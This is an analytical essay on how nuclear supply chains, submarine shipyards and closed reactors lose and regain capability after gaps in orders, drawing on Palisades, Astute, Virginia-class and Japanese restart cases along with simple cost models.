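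Suppliers took time to leave after orders stopped. Reactors already under construction still needed parts, and a firm's certificate could remain valid for up to three years after the firm lost interest in it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the number of American firms with N-stamps had already dropped 15–20% since 1979, but Lockwood's series shows no real fall until 1983. Firms then left quickly, and more than two-thirds of the component makers had gone by 1990. The office had correctly warned that the number of suppliers might shrink to a third, but it expected this to take three to five years and it took about seven.

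The number of component makers then settled at 78 between 2002 and 2005 and rose by almost a third over the next five years, as utilities planned new reactors. Some firms evidently returned to the business, or entered it, on the prospect of orders alone. But the count reached only about a quarter of its 1980 level.

The latest figures, for 2018, are 264 in the United States and 390 elsewhere. They probably overstate any recovery, because ASME's data seems to have switched from counting companies to counting certificates between 2014 and 2015, when the American figure jumped from 151 to 378. If American firms still held about two certificates each, 264 would mean roughly 125 firms. The American figure also fell from 351 to 272 in 2017, the year V.C. Summer's owners abandoned the project.

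Sandia National Laboratories' *Global Trends of ASME "N-Stamp" Certifications for Nuclear Component Vendors* is more optimistic, concluding that American component manufacturing is "alive and well", with China now second in new certificates. However, its data begin in 1989, after most of the decline. Firms are still becoming certified. The engineering company Black & Veatch (2026), for example, announced in July that it had earned four types of certificate. Certificate counts don't show how many parts the certified firms could deliver in a year.

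### The forgings that few presses can make

Very few factories can make the largest steel parts of a reactor. A modern plant needs nearly 200 forgings, and dozens of firms can make the small and medium ones, according to IndustryWeek's *U.S. Cedes Capability for Largest Nuclear Forgings*. The reactor vessel is much harder to make. Designers want each section forged in one piece, because inspectors must check every weld throughout the plant's life. That requires a press with a force of about 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes and ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes.

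In 2008 only Japan Steel Works could make the central part of the largest reactor vessels in a single piece. The Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008) describes how workers poured five ladles of molten steel, each holding 120 tons, into a single ingot, then reheated and pressed it five times over three weeks. The company could make forgings for only four vessels a year, and utilities were paying $100 million deposits to hold a place in line. Its chief executive thought a competitor would need more than five years to catch up. In March 2008, Sharon Squassoni of the Carnegie Endowment told Congress that the waiting list was two years long (House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, *Nuclear Power in a Warming World*, 2010).

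The bottleneck eased faster than the chief executive expected. Westinghouse needed 23 forgings for each AP1000 and thought it could buy 10 to 15 of them elsewhere, according to The Electricity Forum's *Nuclear revival bumps against atrophy*. South Korea's Doosan expected to be able to make all 23 by 2010 and won the reactor vessel contracts for Vogtle and V.C. Summer. World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants* lists the following capacity, though some entries are several years old.

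| Company | Largest press (tonnes) | Largest ingot (tonnes) | Vessel sets a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works | 14,000 | 650 | 12 |
| Doosan, South Korea | 17,000 | 540 | Perhaps 5 |
| China First Heavy Industries | 15,000 | 715 | 5 |
| Shanghai Electric, China | 16,500 | 600 | 6 |
| OMZ Izhora, Russia | 15,000 | 600 | At least 4 |
| Framatome, France | 11,300 | 500 | Not listed |
| ATI, United States | 15,000 | 175 | Not listed |
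| Lehigh, United States | 10,000 | 270 | Not listed |

The United States still had no capacity for ultra-large forgings in 2025, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Advanced nuclear energy supply chains* (2025). It may never have had this capacity, though people often describe it as lost. In the 1970s US Steel and Bethlehem Steel had 8,000-tonne presses and handled ingots of up to 300 tonnes, enough for the reactor vessels of that time. Reactors then grew, and American forges did not invest to keep up. One American company now has a big enough press for the AP1000, but its ingots are half the 350 tonnes that Westinghouse considers the minimum, because it has no steelworks that can supply bigger ones.

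Engineers can sometimes design around the lack of a suitable forge. Builders in the United States and France used to weld reactor vessels together from smaller forgings. Canada's first reactor designers could not find a domestic firm to make a large vessel, so they put the fuel in hundreds of small pressure tubes. That design requires operators to monitor all the tubes and carry out an expensive refurbishment midway through the reactor's life.

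### Le Creusot, a forge that survived

Framatome's forge at Le Creusot, in Burgundy, kept its press, workforce and customers when orders were scarce. Areva, then France's main reactor builder, acquired it in 2006 to depend less on Japan Steel Works. A decade later, Areva disclosed irregularities in about 400 of the forge's manufacturing records dating back to 1965, some of which had been falsified.

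The disclosure came after inspectors found too much carbon in steel forged there for the Flamanville 3 reactor vessel. Excess carbon makes steel less tough, so a part may fracture suddenly, according to a review the engineer John Large wrote for Greenpeace, quoted in Asia Times. Investigators then checked Japanese-made steam generator parts in thirteen French reactors.

Le Creusot would have counted as intact capacity in a tally of suppliers or presses, even though the forge was falsifying records. The slump in orders is a poor explanation for this, because the falsification began before France's large reactor-building program and continued while the forge was busy. Long experience evidently did not keep the forge's records accurate, and a country that keeps a supplier in business still has to inspect the supplier's products.

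Certificates have a similar weakness. In *The N-stamp*, a critical blog post, Devanney points out that the stamp certifies a firm's quality program, not each product, and that the maker of the defective AP1000 modules held three stamps. He prefers the practice in shipbuilding, where insurers require an independent society to check the design and witness every test, for about 2% of the ship's price. He overstates the contrast, because ASME's system also includes outside inspectors. But buyers who rely on a certificate instead of visiting the factory may not learn that a part is bad until it arrives.

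### Keeping suppliers without new reactors

Operating reactors need spare parts and upgrades, which probably explains why the number of American component makers stopped falling at 78. The Office of Technology Assessment expected firms to survive if they sold replacement parts or their nuclear products differed from their ordinary ones only in the paperwork. Firms that made specialized equipment for new plants were already closing or mothballing their factories, though some reactor vendors maintained their skills through Navy work.

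Maintaining existing plants preserves the supply of parts that wear out. It does much less for reactor vessels, because plant owners replace steam generators and vessel heads but not the vessel itself. It also preserves only the capacity that existing plants need. *Supply Chain*, from the power industry's research institute EPRI, describes nuclear-grade parts as generally available for today's plants but calls for more suppliers to serve advanced reactors. In a survey in the Nuclear Fabrication Consortium's *Nuclear Fabrication Supply Chain*, 67% of respondents said they were not ready for a large nuclear revival. The consortium found it reassuring that nuclear suppliers also serve other markets, which keeps their methods up to date.

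Foreign suppliers can fill a gap, as Doosan did for the AP1000, if they have spare capacity and both governments allow the trade. They help less when many countries order at once, as buyers feared in 2008. Domestic firms may also struggle to win the work back. One American supplier told the Office of Technology Assessment that if foreign equipment became standard, "we'll never get that business back".

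Plant owners can also buy ordinary industrial parts and qualify them for nuclear use, a process called commercial-grade dedication. The buyer works out which properties a part needs to do its safety job, such as its dimensions, material or response to an electrical signal. It then confirms that the part has them by testing it, auditing the maker's controls, watching its manufacture or, in some cases, relying on a documented record of good performance. Buyers can misuse this process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned plant owners in *IE Information Notice No. 83-79* (1983) about commercial valves that had apparently been used improperly in safety systems.

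Dedication works well for relays, motors and other standard products whose important properties a buyer can measure. It cannot replace a stamp where a plant's license requires one, and it cannot relieve a shortage of large forgings. No one makes reactor vessels for the ordinary commercial market, and a test on one small sample may miss a weak spot elsewhere in hundreds of tonnes of steel.

### Suppliers and buyers waiting for each other

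A supplier wants firm orders before it invests, but a utility wants to know that suppliers exist before it orders a reactor. Japan Steel Works had good reason to hesitate in 2008, because its orders had plummeted after Germany decided in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and it had lost money for three years in a row. A manager at the forge told The Japan Times, "Our concern is the U.S.", because he was unsure how many of the planned American reactors would be built. American companies were then preparing applications for as many as 31 reactors, of which they finished two.

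The company tripled its capacity anyway, from four vessel sets a year to twelve, at a cost of about ¥80 billion ($837 million). After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it expected orders to fill only 70% of the larger plant's capacity.

Those figures give a rough idea of the gamble. Eight more sets a year for $837 million comes to about $105 million for each additional set of annual capacity. Leaving out interest, and supposing that orders either come for N years or not at all, the investment pays if:

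p × N × m > K

If a supplier earns $30 million on each set (an assumed figure) and would sell one a year for ten years, capacity that costs $105 million is worth paying for only if the orders have at least a 35% chance of coming. If a government or a group of buyers pays half the cost, a 17.5% chance is enough. A signed contract helps more, because it makes the orders more likely.

Most public efforts try to change one of those two terms. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE speaks to supply chain issues affecting the nuclear industry*, in 2022 the US Energy Department recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, which would lower K. It also recommended tax incentives that "send a clear demand signal". Idaho National Laboratory has since warned that suppliers must begin investing soon if the United States wants to build many advanced reactors from domestic parts in the 2030s.

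The American nuclear industry is also developing a way to start making large safety-related components earlier, according to its trade group, NEI (2025). Manufacturers have traditionally waited until the plant's owner applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a license. Starting earlier could shorten the wait for a vessel, but somebody would have to pay for the work without knowing whether the plant will get its license.

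The European Commission set up an industrial alliance for small reactors in 2024 that brings together developers, possible buyers and suppliers. Britain's defense ministry bought Sheffield Forgemasters in 2021, whose heavy forgings the country needs for its submarines. State ownership lets the company invest without first finding a reactor customer. The $80 billion announced in 2025 for new American plants could do more for suppliers than any of these measures, once utilities sign contracts.

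## Submarine building after gaps in orders

In Britain and the United States, the government is the only customer for nuclear submarines, and both governments consider them essential. If prices rise after a gap in orders, they may order fewer boats or accept later delivery, but they are unlikely to end their programs. A similar price rise might end a reactor program. Submarine building therefore shows what a gap does to an industry when the customer is willing to pay for the restart.

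### Barrow between Vanguard and Astute

Almost all of Britain's nuclear submarines come from one shipyard, at Barrow in northwest England. It employed more than 13,000 people while it built one class after another. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the American research organization RAND for Britain's Ministry of Defence, reports that after the Cold War the ministry dropped its plans for an ambitious new attack submarine and spent years settling on a cheaper one, the Astute class. Employment at Barrow fell to about 3,000.

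Submarine work at Barrow paused only briefly between November 1999, when the yard finished Vengeance, the last of the Vanguard class of missile submarines, and January 2001, when it laid the keel of Astute. But each stage of construction needs different skills, so people in each trade waited much longer for their next submarine. Nearly eight years passed between the keel-layings of Vengeance and Astute, and nearly nine between their launches. Designers had waited longest, because the Vanguard design was almost 20 years old.

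Barrow built surface ships during part of the gap between submarine orders. This kept some of the workforce employed, but the ships were much simpler than densely packed submarines and competed with Astute for the yard's remaining designers. Many suppliers had also left the industry. The ministry had hoped to reuse equipment from older submarines and expected only four of the 13 major systems to need a new design, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified, partly because the old equipment was no longer available.

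The yard was also out of practice at testing. Three months after Astute's launch in June 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged the bearings of two turbine generators. In 2009 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, put the cost of the Astute contract at £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original price. It also found that the first boat was 57 months late, according to RAND.

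### Separating the gap from the contract and the software

RAND calls the gap a "big contributor" to Astute's problems but does not estimate its share of the overrun. Some of the overrun came from an initial price that was too low. The ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi in March 1997, when officials feared that a new government might cancel the program after the coming election. The price was below both the company's first bid and the ministry's estimate. During negotiations, the allowance for unexpected problems had shrunk from £451 million to £133 million, a reduction equal to almost a quarter of the later overrun.

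The ministry chose the cheaper bid. The losing bidder, which owned the Barrow yard when the competition began, had bid a higher price. It expected suppliers to charge more because they had not designed or built submarine equipment for many years, so at least one company had foreseen part of the cost of the gap.

For Astute, the ministry also cut its staff supervising construction at the Barrow yard from about 50 to four. It had previously led the early design work, but now gave authority over the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. GEC Marconi's design team worked in Farnborough, far from the yard's experienced designers. The contract paid for milestones such as the amount of pipe and cable installed, so workers put these in before engineers had finished the drawings and later had to tear some out. These arrangements would have caused trouble even at a yard with no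 gap in its work.

Design software also caused delays. The ministry assumed that three-dimensional design tools would save labor, but the tools needed extensive changes before anyone could use them for a submarine, and few British designers knew how to use them. The gap probably made this harder, since Barrow had no submarine under way to practice on. But new software can also cause delays at a yard that has kept building. Defense Daily reported that a GAO study found problems with a new design tool had delayed the Columbia class of missile submarines at Electric Boat, the General Dynamics shipyard in Connecticut. However, Electric Boat's designers may also have had a gap in their work. In 2005 the US Navy asked RAND to study how to preserve design skills, because for the first time it faced a period of perhaps several years without a new submarine to design.

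By August 2002 Astute was more than three years late, and in 2003 the ministry brought in about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the others sent detailed drawings from the United States over a secure data link. The Electric Boat staff helped set up the design software and plan the work, and they taught the yard's workers to fit out sections of the hull upright before joining them. An Electric Boat employee eventually became project director at BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard.

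The design then began to progress, though Electric Boat's help was not the only reason, since the ministry had also renegotiated the contract and taken back some of the risk and oversight. A hundred people could not replace the roughly 10,000 who had left Barrow, so if they made a large difference, the yard's most urgent shortage in 2003 was probably of people who knew how to design and plan a submarine. Britain could borrow such people because an ally had kept building submarines and was willing to help.

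### The cost of closing a yard and reopening it

The United States had to decide in the early 1990s whether to let its own submarine industry stop. At the end of the Cold War it was building about three submarines a year, according to War on the Rocks. In 1992 the government canceled the Seawolf class, which it had designed to counter Soviet submarines. Electric Boat and the country's other submarine yard, Newport News in Virginia, still employed about 17,000 people building submarines but had started no new ones since 1991. The Navy had more attack submarines than it needed and could wait several years before ordering replacements.

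The Defense Department asked RAND whether delaying submarine construction would save money. *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 1994) compared two plans. In the first, the Navy would build another Seawolf in 1996 and start a new class later in the decade. In the second, the yards would finish their current boats, stop building submarines, and restart as late as possible without the fleet falling below 40 submarines, which in some cases was 2001.

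A halt until 2001 would cost about $2.75 billion if the yard had no other work. This would cover closing the production line, maintaining it while idle, and rebuilding the workforce and suppliers. If the Navy sent the yard enough submarine overhauls to employ 1,000 people, the cost would fall to about $1.5 billion. Most of the yard's restart cost would come from rebuilding the workforce, because experienced workers can train only a limited number of beginners at once. For the same reason, the first submarine after the halt would take nine years to build instead of six.

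The savings came partly from spending money later, and partly from skipping an expensive Seawolf in favor of a cheaper class. At a discount rate of r, postponing an expense of K by T years reduces its present value by:

K × [1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T]

The study used a discount rate of 5%, at which a five-year delay saves about 22%. If postponement were the only benefit, a halt that cost $2.75 billion would have to delay about $12.7 billion of spending to break even. With overhalls in the yard, it would have to delay only about $6.9 billion. These amounts are somewhat too high, because many of the restart costs would also come later. A lower discount rate makes a halt less attractive, since at 3% the same delay saves only 14%.

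Birkler and colleagues added up the costs of building and operating the fleet until 2030 and found that the longest possible halt in construction would save less than $1 billion. This was smaller than the likely error in their estimates, which also left out the cost of solving unexpected technical problems after a restart. They recommended starting new submarines soon. If the Navy could safely operate its submarines for 35 years instead of 30, it would save more than it would by halting construction, though this comparison left out the cost of extending the boats' lives.

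Barrow's record gives a rough check on the estimate that a halt would add 50% to construction time at American yards. Vengeance took six years and nine months from keel-laying to commissioning, and Astute took nine years and seven months, or 42% longer. But Astute was the first boat of a new class, built under a poor contract and with unfamiliar software, while Vengeance was the last of a familiar class. If those problems caused much of the delay, rebuilding the workforce added less time at Barrow than the estimate suggests. Barrow had also kept some of its workers busy with surface ships, much as overhauls would have done in the United States.

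### Keeping two yards open on few orders

The United States kept building submarines, going ahead with the third Seawolf and ordering the first of the cheaper Virginia-class attack submarines in 1998. Congress approved a plan for Electric Boat and Newport News to build the new boats together. Each yard builds its own set of sections for every submarine, and the two take turns assembling the finished boats. When orders came about once a year, this let each yard practice its work on every boat instead of building a whole submarine every other year.

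The Navy had ordered 41 Virginia-class submarines by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). It ordered two a year from 2011 to 2024 and one in 2025. That leaves 12 in the program's first 13 years, or about one a year, which is less than a third of the rate at the end of the Cold War.

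In the small model of a stall, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to output. Cutting output from three boats a year to 12 boats in 13 years would therefore leave 31% of the old experience, whatever the rate of forgetting. Labor per boat would settle 46% above its old level at a learning rate of 20%, and 11% above it at a rate of 6%. In a complete halt, experience would keep shrinking until little or none was left.

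### Why the yards still cannot build two a year

The Navy raised demand by ordering two boats a year for 14 years, but output did not keep up. The Congressional Research Service reported in February 2025 that the yards had never reached two Virginia-class boats a year and had built only about 1.2 a year since 2022. In June 2025 they were working at a pace of one a year, according to *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress. GAO still used that figure in an August 2026 report, according to The Maritime Executive. The Navy accepted two boats in 2025, but both were more than three years late, and a year's deliveries can reflect work that the yards did much earlier.

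The Navy wants one large Columbia-class missile submarine a year as well as two Virginias, and the same yards build both. Inside Defense reports that GAO blamed growing delays to the Virginia class largely on a shortage of workers, which the needs of the Columbia class made worse. In an earlier review, covered by the South China Morning Post, GAO also pointed to less experienced workers.

Oakley said the first Columbia would be at least 18 months behind its contract date. In February 2026 a Navy official said it would arrive in 2028, nine months earlier than planned at the time, according to Exchange Monitor's *Acceleration plan pulls first Columbia sub delivery back to 2028, 65% complete* (2026). That would still be about nine months after the contract date. The Navy's fiscal 2027 budget still lists delivery in March 2029, according to 19FortyFive. GAO had earlier called Electric Boat's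 forecasts unrealistic.

Part of the shortage reflects higher targets, so it doesn't prove that the industry lost skill. Yards that had kept every worker and supplier needed for one submarine a year would still have to expand a great deal to build two Virginias and a Columbia. Demand was also less steady than the annual orders suggest. The yards were finishing fewer than two boats a year, so a supplier might hesitate to buy machines for two.

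Worker turnover is another obstacle to expansion. Oakley says newer workers can often earn similar wages in less demanding jobs, while many experienced ones are reaching retirement. A yard that lays people off cannot count on getting them back. According to a Naval Submarine League article that argued for steady orders at Electric Boat, a high percentage of the company's skilled workers did not return when it recalled them.

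The number of American companies making submarine parts fell by 79% in the decades after the Cold War, from about 17,000 to some 3,500, according to Defense One (2024). Some of the remaining companies are the only source of a particular part. The number of certified reactor suppliers fell by about the same percentage, but their customers had stopped ordering new plants altogether. Continued low output of submarines therefore seems to have done little to preserve the number of suppliers, though some of the submarine companies may have merged or left for other reasons.

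Birkler and colleagues had been more optimistic about suppliers. They counted roughly a thousand firms making nonnuclear parts specifically for submarines and thought at most a few dozen products would be hard to replace after a halt. Their count is much narrower than the one Defense One reports, so the later decline does not show how many hard-to-replace products they missed. But even a few missing parts can delay a submarine, as late modules delayed Vogtle.

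### What more than $10 billion has bought

The Defense Department has spent more than $10 billion since fiscal 2018 on expanding the submarine industry, on top of the price of the boats. Oakley reports that the department cannot say how much more it will need or how much the spending has improved construction. GAO examined the files for 15 of the largest investments and found that only a few recorded the supplier's starting performance, the expected improvement and the progress since then. In a separate list of investments, the only stated purpose of one $1.6 million payment was to meet a critical supplier's immediate needs.

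Submarine building did not speed up between 2022 and mid-2025, when much of this money was spent. This doesn't prove that the spending failed, because new machines and trainees take years to affect a submarine's delivery, and construction might have been even slower without them. Better records would help the department judge which investments to repeat.

Higher pay is one of the few measures with early reported results. In April 2025 the Navy changed a contract for Virginia-class boats to include money for raising wages, and one of the builders told GAO that recruiting and retention had already improved. But the raises may draw workers away from nearby yards. A builder of Coast Guard ships told GAO that it lost several people in two weeks to a shipyard that had raised wages with the Navy's help. Where trained workers are scarce, some of the extra money will only move them from one government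 program to another until the yards train more.

### How turnover slows a restart

A simple calculation shows why turnover matters so much, and why a yard with few orders is better placed to expand than one that has closed. Suppose a share a of experienced workers leaves each year, each experienced worker can train m beginners, and a share f of the beginners quits during the year. If the others count as experienced after a year, the experienced workforce multiplies each year by:

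1 − a + m × (1 − f)

In the table, 10% of experienced workers leave each year, and training one beginner takes two experienced workers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Beginners who quit | Growth per year | Years to full size from a third | Years to full size from a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 15% | 7.9 | 16.5 |

A yard that kept a third of its experienced workers through a period of low orders would reach full size in about half the time of a yard that halted work and kept only a tenth. But if half the first yard's beginners quit, it would take slightly longer than the second yard would with low turnover. So a yard that never stopped building can still be short of workers for many years if it cannot keep the people it trains. Real submarine trades take longer than a year to learn, so recoveries would probably be slower.

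During the recovery, training also takes experienced welders away from work on the submarine, so a yard that expands quickly may build less at first. This could be one reason the American yards slowed down while hiring for the Columbia class, although late parts and a larger workload could have had the same effect.

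## What survives idleness: restarted reactors and fiber networks

A shipyard that has lost its welders must train new ones before it can build another submarine. The owner of a closed reactor is better placed, because the most expensive parts of the plant are still standing. Owners are now trying to restart three American reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022, and one has fuel in it again. Telecom companies left a much larger stock of idle equipment in 2001, after burying far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Both cases test whether a technology can resume cheaply if its hardware survives the pause.

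### What a closed reactor loses

A closed reactor keeps its containment building, reactor vessel, turbine and cooling-water intakes, but an American owner loses permission to operate it after certifying to the NRC that it has shut the reactor for good and removed the fuel. Nobody had reversed that step before Holtec International, which bought the Palisades plant in Michigan to dismantle it, asked the NRC to restore the old license conditions. Palisades had been closed for more than three years when it regained its operational status on August 25, 2025 (Poole, 2025, *Summary of Second Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections*).

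Closed reactors also lose their workers. When the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa closed in 2020, it kept a few dozen employees, while hundreds lost their jobs and mostly moved away, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). Control room operators need individual licenses and regular training, so even those who return have to requalify. Spare parts go to other plants or become hard to replace.

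A closed plant can also lose its right to connect to the grid. Constellation, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, got federal approval to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

### Cracked tubes at Palisades

Palisades is an 805-megawatt reactor that opened in 1971. Its previous owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 because of cheap natural gas and upcoming maintenance bills. Holtec had never operated a nuclear plant, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*, but it applied for federal money to restart Palisades about a week after completing the purchase.

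The worst equipment problem was in the two steam generators. Each contains 8,219 tubes with walls about a millimeter thick. Hot water from the reactor flows through the tubes and boils clean water outside them. In 2020, at the last inspection before the closure, inspectors found four signs of cracking where the tubes pass through their supports. Poole (2024), in *Summary of Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections*, reported 1,163 such signs, and the final count was 1,213.

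Critics blame neglect for the damage to the steam generators at Palisades. Owners normally fill idle steam generators with treated water to protect them, a practice called wet layup, but Palisades began this only once Holtec planned to restart the plant. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear cites an NRC employee as saying that the generators went without wet layup for about two years. The Washington Examiner's *Investigation of Michigan nuclear power plant reveals extensive safety issues* also attributes the damage to improper storage.

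NRC staff think most of the cracking probably happened while the reactor was still running. In the meeting transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (NRC, 2025), they point out that about six in ten of the cracks at the supports were at the lowest two levels, where the tubes are hottest. This suggests that operating heat drove the cracking. Inspectors who rechecked records from earlier inspections also found faint signals at the same spots. The tubes are made of an alloy known to crack, and an earlier owner already expected to replace the generators when it proposed selling the plant in 2006.

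The staff's explanation is more convincing, but it leaves some room for damage during the shutdown. Holtec's analysis assumed that all the cracks were just below detectable size in 2020 and grew only while the plant was running. On that assumption, they would have had to deepen by 9% of the wall thickness per year of full-power operation, about four times the rate that industry data suggest for a reactor that runs as cool as Palisades. The required rate would be lower if the cracks also grew during the shutdown or if inspectors missed detectable cracks in 2020. If most of the damage came from operation, Palisades would have needed major repairs even without closing, and the shutdown did not cause most of their cost.

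Plugging every cracked tube would have put one generator over its limit of 15% of tubes out of service. Holtec instead got permission to line tubes with short metal sleeves, which let water keep flowing (NRC's *Issuance of Amendment No. 281 Regarding a Change to Technical Specifications*). Workers installed 2,971 sleeves in 732 tubes, about two-thirds of them as a precaution at places that had not cracked. The 23 most worrying flaws passed pressure tests without leaking. But the analysis NRC staff reviewed in late 2025 covered only a year and a half of full-power operation before the next inspection, with little margin for the cracks at the supports.

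### A restart a year behind schedule

Holtec originally planned to generate power at Palisades in 2025. In late 2025 it told FOX 17 (*'Restart remains on track'*) that it expected the plant to return to service in early 2026 and that the project was under budget. By July 2026, according to Holtec International's *Palisades’ Methodical March Toward Restart Reaches a Major Milestone* (2026), the company had finished the last major projects, including the turbine refurbishment and a new fuel-handling machine, but more than 5,000 smaller jobs remained.

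Workers began loading fuel at Palisades in late August, but one assembly tipped 30 degrees after they had put it in place. Holtec couldn't retrieve it with the usual machine and had to build special equipment, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). In late October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant might restart by the end of November (WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). It was still shut down on November 30, when World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was closed up, but Holtec still had to test its systems and heat it to operating conditions. Holtec has promised to sell power from March 1, 2027.

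Palisades' organization may be taking as long to rebuild as its equipment. NRC inspectors found that employees in quality assurance and supply chain might hesitate to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026) says an independent team will interview workers in December and report in January. These departments help make sure that parts meet nuclear standards, so an unreported concern could let a substandard part into the plant. Such problems also occur at plants that never closed, and the shutdown may have had little to do with this one.

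### Crane and Duane Arnold

Three Mile Island 1, which Constellation has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, ran until September 20, 2019, beside the reactor that partly melted down in 1979 (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*). Its steam generators, replaced in 2009, are much newer than those at Palisades. Constellation plans to restart the reactor in 2027 with the help of a $1 billion federal loan (Fox Business' *Energy secretary says grid must be built for ‘peak demand’*), and Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years. In September 2026 the NRC and the Energy Department concluded that a restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)).

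Duane Arnold was already due to close when a windstorm damaged its cooling towers in August 2020. Its owner, NextEra, aims to restart it by early 2029, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026), and the NRC plans to finish the licensing by January 2028. Google will take most of the power. NextEra is also modernizing the control room, which still has equipment from the 1960s.

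### How much cheaper is a restart?

None of the three owners has published a final cost. The table uses federal loan amounts for two plants and Constellation's 2024 estimate for Crane, so its cost figures are only rough.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Closed | Planned return | Known amount | Per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 805 | May 2022 | No date given | $1.52 billion loan | $1,900 |
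| Crane | 835 | September 2019 | 2027 | $1.6 billion estimate | $1,900 |
| Duane Arnold | 615 | August 2020 | Early 2029 | Loan of up to $1.9 billion | $3,100 |

Vogtle cost about $11,000 per kilowatt before interest. Palisades would look cheap by comparison even if one counted all its public support as a cost. The Nation lists $1.3 billion for two cooperatives that will buy the power and $300 million from Michigan. With the loan, that comes to about $3,900 per kilowatt, not including Holtec's own spending. Restarts may also be cheaper than getting more power out of working reactors. Constellation and Google plan to add 890 megawatts that way for $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*.

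An old reactor will not last as long as a new one, so a fairer comparison spreads the cost over the years of use. If a plant costs K, runs for N years and pays interest at a rate r, its yearly capital charge is:

K × r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)]

At 7% interest over 60 years, Vogtle's capital cost works out to about $780 per kilowatt a year. A restart costing $1,900 per kilowatt would match that annual cost if the reactor ran for less than three years, and one costing $3,900 would match it if the reactor ran for just over six. Palisades' current license expires in 2031, and Holtec hopes to run the plant for at least 30 more years. Old plants can be expensive to run and repair, which is partly why these plants closed, but the difference in capital cost is very large.

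All three plants closed when power was cheap, and their owners decided to restart them after demand rose and governments or technology companies offered money. This supports the view that capability returns with demand, at least where the plant is still standing. But the three reactors together would produce only about as much as the new pair at Vogtle, and the country has few other intact closed reactors. Restarting a reactor also gives no practice in pouring its foundations or forging its vessel.

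### Longer halts in Tennessee, Alabama and Japan

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, has completed two projects after much longer gaps. It shut Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama in 1985 over safety problems and restarted it in 2007, after 22 years. The restart cost about $1.8 billion, or roughly $1,600 per kilowatt, even though workers had to replace much of the plant's equipment. TVA had kept the operating license and was already running two almost identical reactors next door, so it had trained staff and could use those reactors as a model.

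Construction of Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee began in 1973, and TVA stopped work in 1985 with the reactor unfinished. By the time it resumed work in 2007, TVA had taken some of the parts for its other reactors. It expected to spend about $2.5 billion and finish within roughly five years. The reactor entered service in October 2016, and the second phase cost $4.7 billion, or about $4,100 per kilowatt. In 2012 TVA blamed the overrun largely on poor planning, including starting construction before enough of the engineering was complete, a mistake Vogtle's builders soon repeated on a new design.

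Some of the old equipment at Watts Bar 2 did not last. Part of its condenser, which turns used steam back into water, failed in 2017 and kept the reactor offline for months. The steam generators were decades old when TVA replaced them in 2022, after less than six years of service. Estimates of the cost of finishing an old plant can therefore leave out expenses that come soon after it opens.

Japan has restarted reactors on a larger scale. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut all its reactors and created a new regulator with stricter rules. The first reactor to restart under those rules was Sendai 1, in August 2015, after about four years idle. Onagawa 2 was idle for more than 13 years and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 for nearly 14. By early 2026, 15 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted.

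Minor faults were common soon after restart. Seawater leaked into the condenser at Sendai within days, and the utility stopped Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 soon after startup because of a control rod alarm. Many operators at the plants that restarted later had never run a live reactor, so utilities trained them on simulators and at working power stations. But most of the delay came from safety upgrades, regulators, courts and the need for local consent. The safety work at Onagawa 2 cost about ¥570 billion, or roughly $4,600 per kilowatt, and much of it protects against earthquakes and tsunamis that the old plant could not have withstood. Because this spending made the plant safer, it is a poor measure of the damage from standing idle.

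### Whether the length of the closure matters

These cases show no simple relation between how long a reactor was closed and how much it cost to restart. Browns Ferry 1 was idle for about five times as long as Palisades has been, yet its restart cost less per kilowatt, even allowing for some inflation. The condition of the major equipment, the strictness of new rules and the presence of a working sister reactor seem to matter more. There are too few cases to measure each effect, and the sample leaves out closed reactors in such bad condition that nobody tried to restart them.

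Preservation depends on whether the owner expects to return. Suppose that proper care costs c a year for T years, would save S in repairs, and the owner sees a probability p of restarting. Ignoring interest, preservation pays if:

p × S > c × T

If maintaining an idle reactor costs $5 million a year for four years and would save $100 million on a restart, it is worth paying for when the chance of a restart is more than 20%. A company that plans to demolish the plant sees almost no chance of a restart and spends nothing on maintenance. Japan's utilities always hoped to restart most of their reactors, so they had reason to maintain them. A temporary halt may therefore do less physical damage than a closure that was meant to be permanent but is later reversed.

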